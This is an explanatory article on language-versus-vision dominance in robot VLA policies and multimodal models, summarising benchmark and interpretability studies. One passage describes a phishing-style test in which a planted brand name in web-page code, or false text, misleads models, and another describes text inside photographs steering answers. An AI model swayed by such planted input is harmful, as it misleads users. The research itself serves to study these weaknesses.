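# Language channel dominance in vision-language-action policies and its safety consequences

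## What are a robot policy's language and vision channels?

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots. Robot recordings are scarce, but a VLM has already learned from the web what a soup can looks like and what people call it. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, say that the datasets of traditional robot learning are several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models.

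A vision-language-action policy receives text through its language channel and images through its vision channel. Many experiments on vision-language models (VLMs) find that when text contradicts an image, the model's answer follows the text, and a robot policy built from a VLM might do the same. Either channel can make a robot less safe if it dominates. A robot that follows the text after the scene has changed may reach for the wrong object, and people can't redirect a robot that acts on the scene regardless of what they tell it.

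Suppose a robot arm stands over a table that holds a can of alphabet soup, some tomato sauce, a few other groceries and a basket. Someone types, "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket."

### One control step

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a policy developed at Stanford. At each control step, a camera photographs the table. An image encoder divides the photograph into small squares, called patches, and turns them into 256 vectors (lists of numbers). A lookup table supplies a vector for each word, or piece of a word, in the instruction. A projection network converts the patch vectors into the same format as the word vectors so that the model can join them in one sequence. The sequence can also include a vector for the arm's joint angles and gripper. Each slot in the sequence is called a token. Black, Brown and colleagues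 (2024) use the word in this loose sense in *π0*, for a word, an image patch or a movement.

The sequence then passes through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes content between tokens in proportions computed for each input. For each token, the layer scores how well every other token matches it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the other tokens' content by those weights. The slot for the patch that shows the can may take in information from the word "soup", and a slot for a movement can draw on both. In OpenVLA-OFT all tokens can attend to one another, so after a few layers a vector in an image slot may carry information that came in as words. "Language channel" and "vision channel" therefore refer to the inputs, since the two are not cleanly separated deeper in the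 network.

The sequence ends with empty slots for movements, and the model fills all of them in one pass. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. In their simulated tests, Kim and colleagues had the model produce eight movements (56 numbers) at a time, a group called an action chunk. The arm carries out the whole chunk, the camera takes a new picture, and the computation starts again with the same eleven words.

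Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs keep no record of earlier steps. Halfway through the task, when the can is in the gripper, the instruction is still "pick up the alphabet soup". Only the current image and the joint readings show that the arm has already picked it up.

### Action heads and the models that recur

The part of the network that turns vectors into movements is the action head. A discrete-token head, as in the original OpenVLA, cuts the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 bins and outputs one bin after another, much as a language model outputs words. A regression head, as in OpenVLA-OFT, computes the numbers directly and learns by reducing the average absolute gap between them and what the human demonstrator did. A flow-matching head starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps towards a plausible chunk:

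A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

Here A is the chunk, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished movements), o is everything the policy has received, including the instruction, and v is the direction of change the network has learned to predict. In π0, Black and colleagues use ten steps of δ = 0.1 to produce a chunk of 50 movements. Flow matching can represent several ways of doing the same task, and Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in frontier systems.

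Five models come up again and again in research on how VLAs use language.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Action head | Where the action head gets the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | 3.3 billion | flow matching | from the VLM, at every layer |
| OpenVLA-OFT | February 2025 | 7 billion | regression | from the last layer only |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | about 3 billion | flow matching | from the VLM, at every layer |
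| SmolVLA | June 2025 | 0.45 billion | flow matching | from the VLM, at alternate layers |
| GR00T N1.7 | April 2026 | 3 billion | flow matching | from the VLM, at every fourth layer by default |

π0 and π0.5 come from the company Physical Intelligence. Both attach a smaller network, the action expert, to the VLM. Its movement tokens can attend to images and words, while a mask stops the image and word tokens from attending to the movements, an arrangement that *Pri4R* (2026) contrasts with OpenVLA-OFT's simpler head. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a small open model meant to be cheap to train and run. GR00T N1.7 is a model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA (2026) released for commercial use. The detail about every fourth layer comes from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), and it is tempting to conclude that GR00T must be hard of hearing. The wiring alone does not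 settle that, since the VLM may already have mixed the words into the image tokens that the action module receives at other layers. Some studies also test the older GR00T N1.5, which has a different VLM.

There is no agreed ranking of VLAs at the end of 2026. Kadam and Parsa, whose survey runs to October, find no single benchmark that the field accepts, and scores on the most popular one cluster near the ceiling: 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 97.9% for the much newer Qwen-VLA, and 98.6% for SimVLA, a half-billion-parameter model with no prior training on robot data. The newest general-purpose models in their survey are π0.7, from April 2026, and Qwen-VLA, from May. The models in the table are mostly a generation older but not obsolete. NEO-VLA, a policy released in November 2026 by a group from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia, performed about as well as π0.5 on real robots,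 according to the trade outlet DoNews in *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). Results on π0.5 probably apply in part to its successor, but π0.7 also accepts pictures of the next subgoal, so part of the goal can now arrive through the vision channel. Findings about the older models may not fully carry over.

### One policy, or a planner and a controller

The systems described so far use a single network to turn pixels and words into movements. Other systems have a planner, usually a VLM, that writes subtasks in words and a separate controller that carries them out. Given the request "put away the groceries" and an image of the table, the planner might write "pick up the alphabet soup", which the controller, itself often a VLA, would take as its instruction. Hi Robot works this way, with a version of π0 as the controller.

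With this split, language enters the system in a second place, as an instruction that another model writes for the controller. If that instruction contains a mistake, the controller still receives it in the same form as any other request.

π0.5 falls in between. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use one model for both jobs: it first writes a subtask and then generates movements to match. They factor the policy as

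π(A, s | o, ℓ) = π(A | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the user's request, s the subtask that the model writes, o the camera images and joint readings, and A the action chunk. The first factor on the right does not contain ℓ. If the model writes "pick up the tomato sauce" in answer to a request for soup, the movements depend on the sauce sentence alone, and the user's own words have no further route to the arm.

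### What each channel is for

By design, the instruction sets the goal and the image shows the state of the world. "Pick up the alphabet soup" tells the policy which item the user wants, but the policy needs the image to locate the can. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a survey of language in robots and other embodied agents, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly separate specification, which establishes the task that later behaviour should satisfy, from representation, which makes the state of the world available to later decisions. Language can also represent the world, as when a planner writes a description of the scene, but in a plain request to a VLA it specifies the task.

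A robot following instructions is in a different situation from a VLM answering questions. If a user tells a VLM that a can is blue but shows it a red one, the text and the image contradict each other. A request for soup can't contradict the image, except perhaps by implying that there is some soup. A properly trained policy would therefore not need to favor one channel over the other.

Training data can let a policy rely on one channel and neglect the other. If every recording with this arrangement of groceries shows someone fetching the soup, the picture alone predicts the task, and the instruction doesn't help the policy imitate the recordings. If the soup always stands in the same spot, the word "soup" predicts a place, and the policy can do well in training without finding the can in the image. Success on familiar tasks does not reveal either problem, which is why Guo and colleagues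 warn that task success measures the complete system and does not by itself show what language contributed.

### LIBERO and its four suites

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *LIBERO* to study whether robots can keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and VLA researchers later adopted it as a standard benchmark. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm. The simulator scores a task as complete when logical conditions such as In(soup, basket) hold. The success rate is the share of episodes that end with the task complete.

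VLA studies generally use four suites of ten tasks:

- **Spatial** always asks for a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only their positions tell them apart.
- **Object** asks for a different item each time. The request for alphabet soup belongs here.
- **Goal** keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes only what the robot should do with them.
- **Long** has tasks with several stages.

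In LIBERO's Goal suite, an image taken before the arm moves is equally consistent with all ten tasks. Picking one of ten equally likely tasks takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, all of which must come from the instruction. In the Object suite, the arrangement on the table can reveal the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction still completed 96% of episodes in Object but only 12% in Goal, about what choosing a task at random would achieve. Averaging over the suites hides this difference, so a high LIBERO score is weak evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

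Even a high score in Goal shows little about how well a policy understands language, because the policy only needs to tell ten fixed sentences apart, and any ten distinct labels would work as well. Liu and colleagues saw a hint of this in the smaller policies they trained before VLAs came to dominate the benchmark. Those policies did no better with encodings of the full task descriptions than with encodings of the task numbers.

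### Three meanings of "dominance"

When researchers write that one channel dominates, they may be referring to any of three measurements, which can give different results for the same policy.

Some studies measure attention by adding up the weight that the movement tokens, or the model's output, place on image tokens and on word tokens. A large share for the image may reflect only how many tokens it takes up. For example, one camera view in OpenVLA-OFT takes up 256 tokens, and the soup request has eleven words. If each word is one token and every token gets equal weight, the image receives about 96% of the attention that the two share. Attention to a token also doesn't show that its content changed the movement.

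Other studies remove a channel and measure how far success falls. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for both channels. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera image was black, while a blank instruction left OpenVLA-OFT's results in the Object suite largely unchanged. Vision dominates in this sense, but this is to be expected, since a robot that cannot see cannot locate an object, however much weight its policy gives to the instruction. A small drop also doesn't show that a policy ignores an input when it is available, because another input may make up for the loss. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes because the wrist camera compensated.

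The remaining test puts the two channels in conflict. The experimenter leaves the table as it was in the soup recordings, changes the request to tomato sauce, and watches what the arm picks up. This test comes closest to what a user would mean by dominance, and it matters most for safety because it shows whether a person can change what the robot does. The result depends heavily on the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that one architecture completed the instructed task on 97% of trials where only the words identified it, and on none where the layout identified it. On the same layout-identified episodes, π0.5 followed the changed instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time, so a failure to fetch the sauce does not prove that the arm followed the scene instead.

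## Do multimodal models trust text over images?

Before vision-language models (VLMs), smaller networks trained to answer questions about photographs could often guess the answer without the photograph. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues responded with a rebalanced set of questions that made guessing less successful, as Singla, Garg and colleagues recount in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). Today's VLMs do need the image. When Singla and colleagues withheld the pictures from six open models, accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%.

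A model might still disregard the image when text contradicts it. Text dominance, in the behavioural sense, is a tendency to answer according to the text when the two conflict.

### Ten models and a false description

The best-known evidence for text dominance comes from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs (the VQAv2 dataset), scanned documents, maths problems with figures, and screenshots of web pages whose brand the model had to name. Each model received each question with its image and one of three kinds of text. Matching text contained the right answer, corrupted text supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text was a Wikipedia passage. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

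To see which source a model followed, the researchers first collected its answer from the image alone and its answer from the text alone. They kept the questions on which those two answers differed, and then showed the model both sources together. If p_txt is the share of these questions on which the final answer equals the text-only answer, and p_img the share on which it equals the image-only answer, then the Text Preference Ratio is

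TPR = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

A model that sides with the text in 60 conflicts out of 100, with the image in 20, and with neither in 20 has a ratio of 75%. These are some of the results for VQAv2 with corrupted text:

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with corrupted text | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
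| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost about two thirds of its accuracy when given a false sentence or two, while Claude Sonnet's accuracy stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet also had the lowest score of the five on the images alone, so a model that reads images well does not necessarily rely on them when the text conflicts. The ratio can miss some of the harm from false text. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in well under half of the conflicts that the ratio counts, yet it lost 35 points of accuracy. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text, and a false description can presumably lead a model to give such an answer.

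The preference also varied considerably between tasks within each model. With corrupted text, GPT-4o's ratio was 1% on web pages and 49% on maths problems, while Qwen2-VL-7B's was 3% and 70%. The web-page task imitates a phishing site that plants another company's name in its code. Molmo-7B-D, an open model, identified the correct brand 87% of the time without the planted name and 41% with it.

Deng and colleagues then looked for things that change the preference:

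- **Model size** helped somewhat. In the LLaVA-NeXT family the ratio on VQAv2 fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 74% at 13 billion and 68% at 34 billion.
- **Prompting** did little. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text moved its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%.
- **Token order** mattered in Phi-3.5, the one model they tested for it. Placing the text before the image increased the preference for text.
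- **Apparent relevance** mattered too. Passages that shared vocabulary with the question swayed the models more than passages plainly about something else, even when neither helped to answer it.

Training had a much larger effect than any of these. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some of which paired an image with false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy with corrupted text from 29% to 71%. Accuracy fell by two points on images alone and by five points when the text was correct. Since so few examples largely removed the preference for text, it is unlikely to be built into the architecture.

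They suggest that text dominance arises because VLMs see far more pure text than paired text and images in training. Their mathematical argument gives an upper bound on a model's error, and the bound for image-and-text data gets looser as the share of pure text grows. Such a bound is compatible with text dominance but doesn't show that the imbalance causes it.

### The same words, typed or photographed

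Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, kept the content fixed and changed only its form. To find out what each of 13 models would say from memory, they asked it each factual question five times with no supporting material, and kept the question if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the remembered answer, either as ordinary text or as an image of the same passage in black letters on white. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times it was asked.

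Let F_img be the rate at which a model follows the picture of the passage, and F_txt the rate for the typed version. The image-over-text gap is

G = 100 × (F_img − F_txt) / (F_img + F_txt)

The score runs from −100 to 100, and positive values mean the picture had more influence. On the ConflictQA dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage about 53% of the time when it was shown as a picture and 21% when it was shown as text, for a score of 43. Its score on the NQ-SWAP dataset was 23. GPT-5.4 also leaned towards the picture on both datasets, with scores of 15 and 4. GPT-4o leaned towards the picture on one (10) and towards the text on the other (−15).

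Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, less strongly, GPT-5.4 showed a clear preference for images in this test. All ten open models came within ten points of zero on ConflictQA, and the two LLaVA models leaned towards text on both datasets. Lee and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the preference for images as pervasive.

The more striking result came when a model received two passages at once, one typed and one as a picture, each supporting a different answer that contradicted its memory. The question came after both. On ConflictQA the gaps were:

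| Model | Picture first, then text | Text first, then picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38 | +79 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95 | −95 |

Swapping the order of the two passages reversed the overall preference of eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP. InternVL3-8B's preference changed on 67% of ConflictQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 4%, and the small LLaVA model's on none. Testing InternVL3-8B in only one order would have shown a strong preference, but its direction would have depended on the order used.

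Most of the open Qwen and InternVL models followed whichever passage came last, next to the question. Deng and colleagues saw the opposite in Phi-3.5, where text had more influence when it came first. Both results may be right, since the models and materials differ, but together they rule out a simple fix such as always putting the image last. Instructing models to consider both sources was no more reliable. It reduced the imbalance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but raised GPT-5.4's gap from 2 to 71 when the image came first.

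### How far the two studies disagree

The two papers' findings can both hold, despite their seemingly contradictory titles, because they used different kinds of images. Lee and colleagues used rendered passages, which contain only words, and acknowledge that they tested no photographs, charts or figures. A model that follows a rendered passage has read a claim through the vision channel without checking it against how anything looks. In most of Deng and colleagues' VQAv2 questions, the image shows the thing that the text describes. A model could therefore prefer a rendered sentence to a typed one and still prefer either to a photograph of a red can.

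Their single-passage test also measures something different, because it sets each version of the passage, typed or photographed, against the model's memory rather than against the other version. Only the two-passage test sets text against image, as Deng and colleagues did.

Where the two studies can be compared, they agree fairly well. In both, models from the LLaVA family follow the text, and Claude Sonnet models are the least swayed by it. Lee and colleagues undermine the inference from "these models followed the text in this test" to "VLMs trust text". The distinction between words and things matters in practice for a robot, because its camera captures both. A label on a can resembles a passage of text rendered as an image, but the can's shape and colour do not. Words inside a picture can outweigh the rest of it. In *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), text inserted into photographs determined which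 country GPT-4o-mini named in 57% of cases.

### Following the less uncertain source

The results may be mixed because a model follows whichever source leaves it less uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this by pairing pictures of coloured shapes with conflicting text and varying the difficulty of both. A picture might show a plain red square, or a small, half-hidden one among distractors. The text might give the square's colour as blue, or as that of a certain butterfly's wings, which the model must work out.

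They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token y. With H_t for the entropy when the model sees only the text, and H_v when it sees only the image, the relative uncertainty of the text is

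ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, ΔH is −1, which means the text is the easier source. All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as ΔH rose.

The curves had the same shape but different positions along the ΔH axis. Zhang and colleagues call the value of ΔH at which a model follows the text half the time its balance point, and treat it as the model's inherent preference. It was below zero for the Qwen models, which means the text had to be clearly easier than the image for them to follow it half the time. For the LLaVA models it was near zero or above. A simple count of text-following answers reflects both this preference and the model's skill. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but only because it found these particular images easier. Qwen2.5-VL preferred images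 more strongly once difficulty was taken into account.

This helps explain many of the earlier results. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write false descriptions that a model could answer from without the image, and reading an answer in a sentence is easier than finding it in a photograph. They also found that models favoured the text when they were confident about it and unsure of the image, and favoured the image in the opposite case. Lee and colleagues fed images to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the format that LLaVA uses, built from views of 336 by 336 pixels. Without any change to its weights, the model went from slightly preferring rendered passages to a gap of −37, close to LLaVA's −35. Part of LLaVA's apparent trust in text may therefore come from the format in which it receives images.

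A small loss of image clarity can make a model much more likely to follow text that conflicts with the image. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred the images they gave to Qwen3-VL-8B. Without conflicting text, accuracy fell from 85% to 65% at the strongest blur. With conflicting text, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 47% to 3%. Tests that use only clear images would miss this effect, and robots often work with motion blur and poor light.

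Irrelevant text has similar effects, though they are much smaller. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model could answer from text or an image alone, and counted how often it went wrong when they added unrelated material of the other kind. On their main dataset, text distracted all seven models from images, but images almost never distracted them from text. This may not show text dominance, because the text questions were so easy that every model got about 99% or more of them right. On a harder set, five of the seven models were more easily distracted from text than from images, although for one of them the difference was within the margin of error. Models tended to be more easily distracted from the source they handled less well. The correlation between the gap in performance and the gap in distraction rates was 0.86, but it is based on only seven models,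 and no distraction rate on the harder set exceeded 9%.

Relative uncertainty does not explain the reversals that Lee and colleagues produced by swapping two passages. The two entropies come from showing the model one source at a time, so the order of the sources in the combined prompt does not affect them.

It also predicts single answers poorly, at least in a related kind of conflict where the image contradicts the model's expectations and no false text is present. Answering from expectation in such a conflict is called prior override. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption about women playing something on a beach, where a VLM may fill in the expected word, "volleyball", even though the picture shows them playing soccer. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) found that eleven open models followed the image in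 64% to 82% of such conflicts. The models did so less often when the image was blurred or the expectation was stronger, but these two factors together accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases (measured as deviance).

### Arithmetic and charts

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, found that a model's behaviour does not carry over from one task to another, although it should if the model had one stable leaning towards text or images plus a sensitivity to difficulty. In their arithmetic test, an image showed the words of one maths problem and the prompt contained another problem with a different answer. In their chart test, a real chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. The prompt called the two sources A and B and did not favour either.

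The researchers then made one source harder to read while leaving the other clean. They blurred and speckled the images, and deleted or replaced characters in the text. To track the preference they compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers:

m = log p(a_T) / |a_T| − log p(a_I) / |a_I|

Here a_T is the answer the text supports, a_I is the answer the image supports, and |a| is the number of tokens in answer a. An increase in m means a shift towards the text. The result for each item is the shift caused by degrading the text minus the shift caused by degrading the image.

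On arithmetic, five of six open models moved further when the text got worse, but on charts all six moved further when the chart got worse. For Idefics3-8B, the median difference was +3.9 on the larger arithmetic set and −2.2 on charts. The reversal remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy on that source alone, so a larger loss of accuracy on damaged charts does not explain it. It also remained when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables holding the same numbers, so bars and axes are not the cause.

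The cause is still unclear. The arithmetic test presents two unrelated problems, while the chart test gives two pieces of evidence on one question, and the images also differ. Because these differences occur together, we can't attribute the result to the task itself. The result still shows that a preference measured on one task may not hold on another. A ratio measured on photographs of everyday scenes is a weak guide to what a VLM will do with a robot's camera view and an instruction.

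### Frontier models of 2026

There is less evidence on the strongest models, and most of it suggests that they favour images over text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. In each trial, the three inputs supported three different answers. For example, the text might describe a bird squawking while the image showed traffic and the recording contained music. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image's answer in 72% of trials and the text's in 7%. Gemini 3 Flash chose the image's answer in 82% of trials, and eight of the ten models chose it in more than half.

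The wording of the task probably made the models more likely to choose the image. They had to say what the example was "mainly about", and a photograph is a more natural subject than a one-line statement beside it. The task also had no correct answer, whereas the text in Deng and colleagues' test was false. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, chose the text 52% of the time with all three inputs, but favoured the image once Yan and colleagues removed the sound, even though the models had mostly ignored it.

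In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, whether GPT-5.6-Luna favored text or images depended on the task, as it did for the smaller models. When both sources were clean, it followed the text in 60% to 66% of the arithmetic conflicts that had a clear winner. In the chart test, it overwhelmingly followed the chart, and chose the report's answer only 3.5% of the time even when the chart was slightly blurred. Gemini-3.5-Flash chose the report's answer 14% of the time under the same blur. Both models chose the report's answer far more often once the chart became hard to read.

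Vankadaru and DuTell tested the newest models with published results, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on images that contradict expectations. All three relied less on an image as it became less clear. When the researchers cropped the image to the surprising object, the models kept the answer that matched the image 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. So these models take their answer from the relevant part of the image. But the experiment included no false descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the models would resist one, as Claude Sonnet did in 2025.

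These results are more relevant to planners than to robot policies. The common open VLAs are closer in size to the small LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models, whose answers depended most on false text or on the order of the inputs.

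## What makes a multimodal model set the image aside?

Researchers have looked for the cause in how attention spreads over the input, how the network weighs an image against its priors, and the training data. These explanations can all be true, but the evidence for them differs in kind. Much of the work on attention shows only where attention goes, while researchers studying priors have altered images and parts of the network to see whether the answer changes.

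### Attention dilution

An image often enters a VLM as hundreds or thousands of tokens, while a question takes up a few dozen. Many of the image tokens carry nearly the same information, like neighbouring patches of a plain tabletop. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest that attention is spread across so many redundant tokens that each receives very little, which they call attention dilution. They use "text dominance" to mean the resulting pattern of attention, not the model's answers.

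They measure it with two numbers. Let A_T be the total attention that the output tokens give to text, A_O the total they give to everything else, and |T| and |O| the number of tokens of each kind. The Modality Dominance Index is

MDI = (A_T / |T|) / (A_O / |O|)

and the Attention Efficiency Index for text is

AEI = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [|T| / (|T| + |O|)]

The MDI compares the attention that the average text token and the average image token get. The AEI divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. Both equal 1 when every token gets the same attention.

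If 40 text tokens share 45% of the attention and 1,600 image tokens share the other 55%, each text token gets about 1.1% and each image token about 0.034%. The MDI is then near 33 and the AEI about 18, although the image receives most of the attention. Wu and colleagues measured similar figures in the last two layers of a real model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an MDI of 33.1 and 54% of the attention on the image.

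To test whether redundancy drives the index up, they repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times and left the text alone. They did this for sound, time series and graphs (networks of linked items), but not for images. The index in the last two layers rose each time:

| Input | Model | Original | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| Time series | ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
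| Graph | GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

Graphs are the exception to text dominance. A graph uses only about 25 tokens, each dense with information, and each gets around five times as much attention as a text token. Copying the graph tokens was enough on its own to reverse this imbalance.

The word "dilution" is slightly misleading. In a single attention operation, a token with match score s_j gets the weight exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k). Extra copies increase this denominator equally for every token, so the ratio between a text token's weight and a non-text token's weight stays the same. The MDI can still rise because copying changes what later layers compute, and because the index averages over many attention heads (parallel attention operations within a layer), which focus on different inputs. The copied data can even gain attention overall. In the time-series test, the reported AEI implies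 that text's total share of attention fell from about 92% to 88% with ten copies, while the MDI more than quadrupled.

A high index also probably does not mean that the model is neglecting the image. Wu and colleagues took MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that filters out questions answerable from text alone, and split its questions into five equal groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's index on each question. In the group with the lowest index, accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. In the group with the highest, it was 30% with the image and 10% without. They conclude that the model under-attends to images most where images matter most. But removing the image cut accuracy in the highest group by two thirds, and it would have changed little if the model had already set the image aside.

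Removing image tokens gave a similar result. When the researchers discarded 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, the index in the last layers fell from 15.6 to about 3.5, whichever tokens they kept. Accuracy stayed at about 33% when they kept the most informative tokens and fell to 30% when they discarded tokens at random. Most of the tokens were redundant, but evening out the attention did not make the model noticeably better at using the image. Wu and colleagues call both indices diagnostic statistics and caution that neither measures causal importance.

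In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for why text tokens get higher match scores. Each score is the product of a query vector, computed for the token that gathers information, and a key vector, computed for the token it might draw on. They argue that queries take shape mostly during training on text and so match text keys better. They found that image keys and text keys lie in separate regions. Their distance measure, which is near zero for two sets of vectors with the same distribution, was 0.94 between image and text keys in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at most 0.02 between two samples of the same kind of key. This separation doesn't prove their explanation, since two distant sets of keys can match a query equally well. Models they trained to bring the keys together scored best or joint best on all 42 pairings of model and benchmark, but their method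 also gives image and text tokens separate trainable components, which may account for part of the gain.

Low attention to the image can also mean that the model has already extracted what it needs. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing Qwen2.5-VL-32B's access to the image tokens at different moments. When the model answered at once, removing access after it had processed the question did not reduce accuracy. When it reasoned step by step, removing access early reduced accuracy, but the loss was smaller once the model had written down the colours it needed. By then the information was available as text, so the image may have determined the answer even if it gets little attention late in the response.

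### Expectation against evidence

Prior override requires no misleading text. In one of the test pictures, a pirate has an eagle on one shoulder, and a model that expects a parrot may report a parrot. Vankadaru and DuTell kept a picture for a given model only if the model preferred the expected answer when it had no image. They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula to each of their eleven open models:

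log [P / (1 − P)] = a log τ − b π + c

P is the probability that the image's answer wins, and the left side is its log-odds. τ is the clarity of the image, which equals 1 / (1 + σ²) for a blur of width σ. π is the strength of the expectation, measured by how much the model prefers the expected answer without the image, compared with the average case. The weights a and b and the constant c differ between models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31, so a blur of width 3 (τ = 0.1) lowers the log-odds by about 0.7. If the image's answer would have won 73% of the time without the blur, it wins about 57% of the time with it.

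The two effects add in log-odds, so blur reduces the image's influence by about the same amount whether the expectation is weak or strong. Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In three LLaVA models, Vankadaru and DuTell also strengthened or weakened the expectation by adding words before the statement the model had to complete, and the answers shifted in the predicted direction.

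The formula predicts individual answers poorly because clarity and expectation together explain little of the variation between cases. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from how strongly each picture supports its answer. τ measures only the amount of blur, and the same amount can ruin one picture but barely affect another.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured that strength case by case, for conflicts between an image and a passage in the prompt. They recorded the preferences of four open models given the passage alone, the image alone, and neither. Their formula for the preference given both is

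s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's, and π₀ is the model's preference when given neither source. e_T and e_V are the shifts that the text and the image each produce alone, and the β's are their weights in a given model. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one source degraded. The formula predicted new cases with both degraded with an R² of 0.69 to 0.86. The R² was 0.45 to 0.61 for a rule that follows whichever source is more confident, which suggests that these models blend the two sources rather than picking one.

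The formula separates the strength of the evidence from the model's preference for its source. Suppose the passage alone shifts the log-odds by +4 and the image alone by −2, the weights are 0.5 for text and 0.8 for images, and π₀ is zero. Then s = 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the model gives the text's answer even though it weights images more heavily. The Text Preference Ratio would count this as a preference for text. Barua and colleagues argue that the "blind faith in text" reported by Deng and colleagues is largely due to stronger evidence in the text rather than a preference for text.

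### How the image's evidence reaches the answer

In the odd pictures that Vankadaru and DuTell used, the visual evidence came mainly from the object that contradicts the expectation. They measured the margin between the model's raw score for the image's answer and its score for the expected one. Blurring only the object lowered this margin by 0.59 to 1.91, while greying out an equal area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. In heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object made the model favour the image's answer 10 to 35 percentage points more often. In clear pictures, however, sharpening or enlarging the object did not help, and cropping the picture to it usually made the results worse. In ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions, the object mattered about as much as the rest of the scene, so its special role may depend on the picture containing one obviously odd thing.

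To find where the network holds the evidence, researchers ran a model on the original picture and replaced part of its internal state with the state from a greyscale copy. If that part held the evidence, the margin fell as it would for a grey picture. The evidence was at the image tokens in the early layers and mostly at the position that produces the answer in the late layers. This shift occurred between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models.

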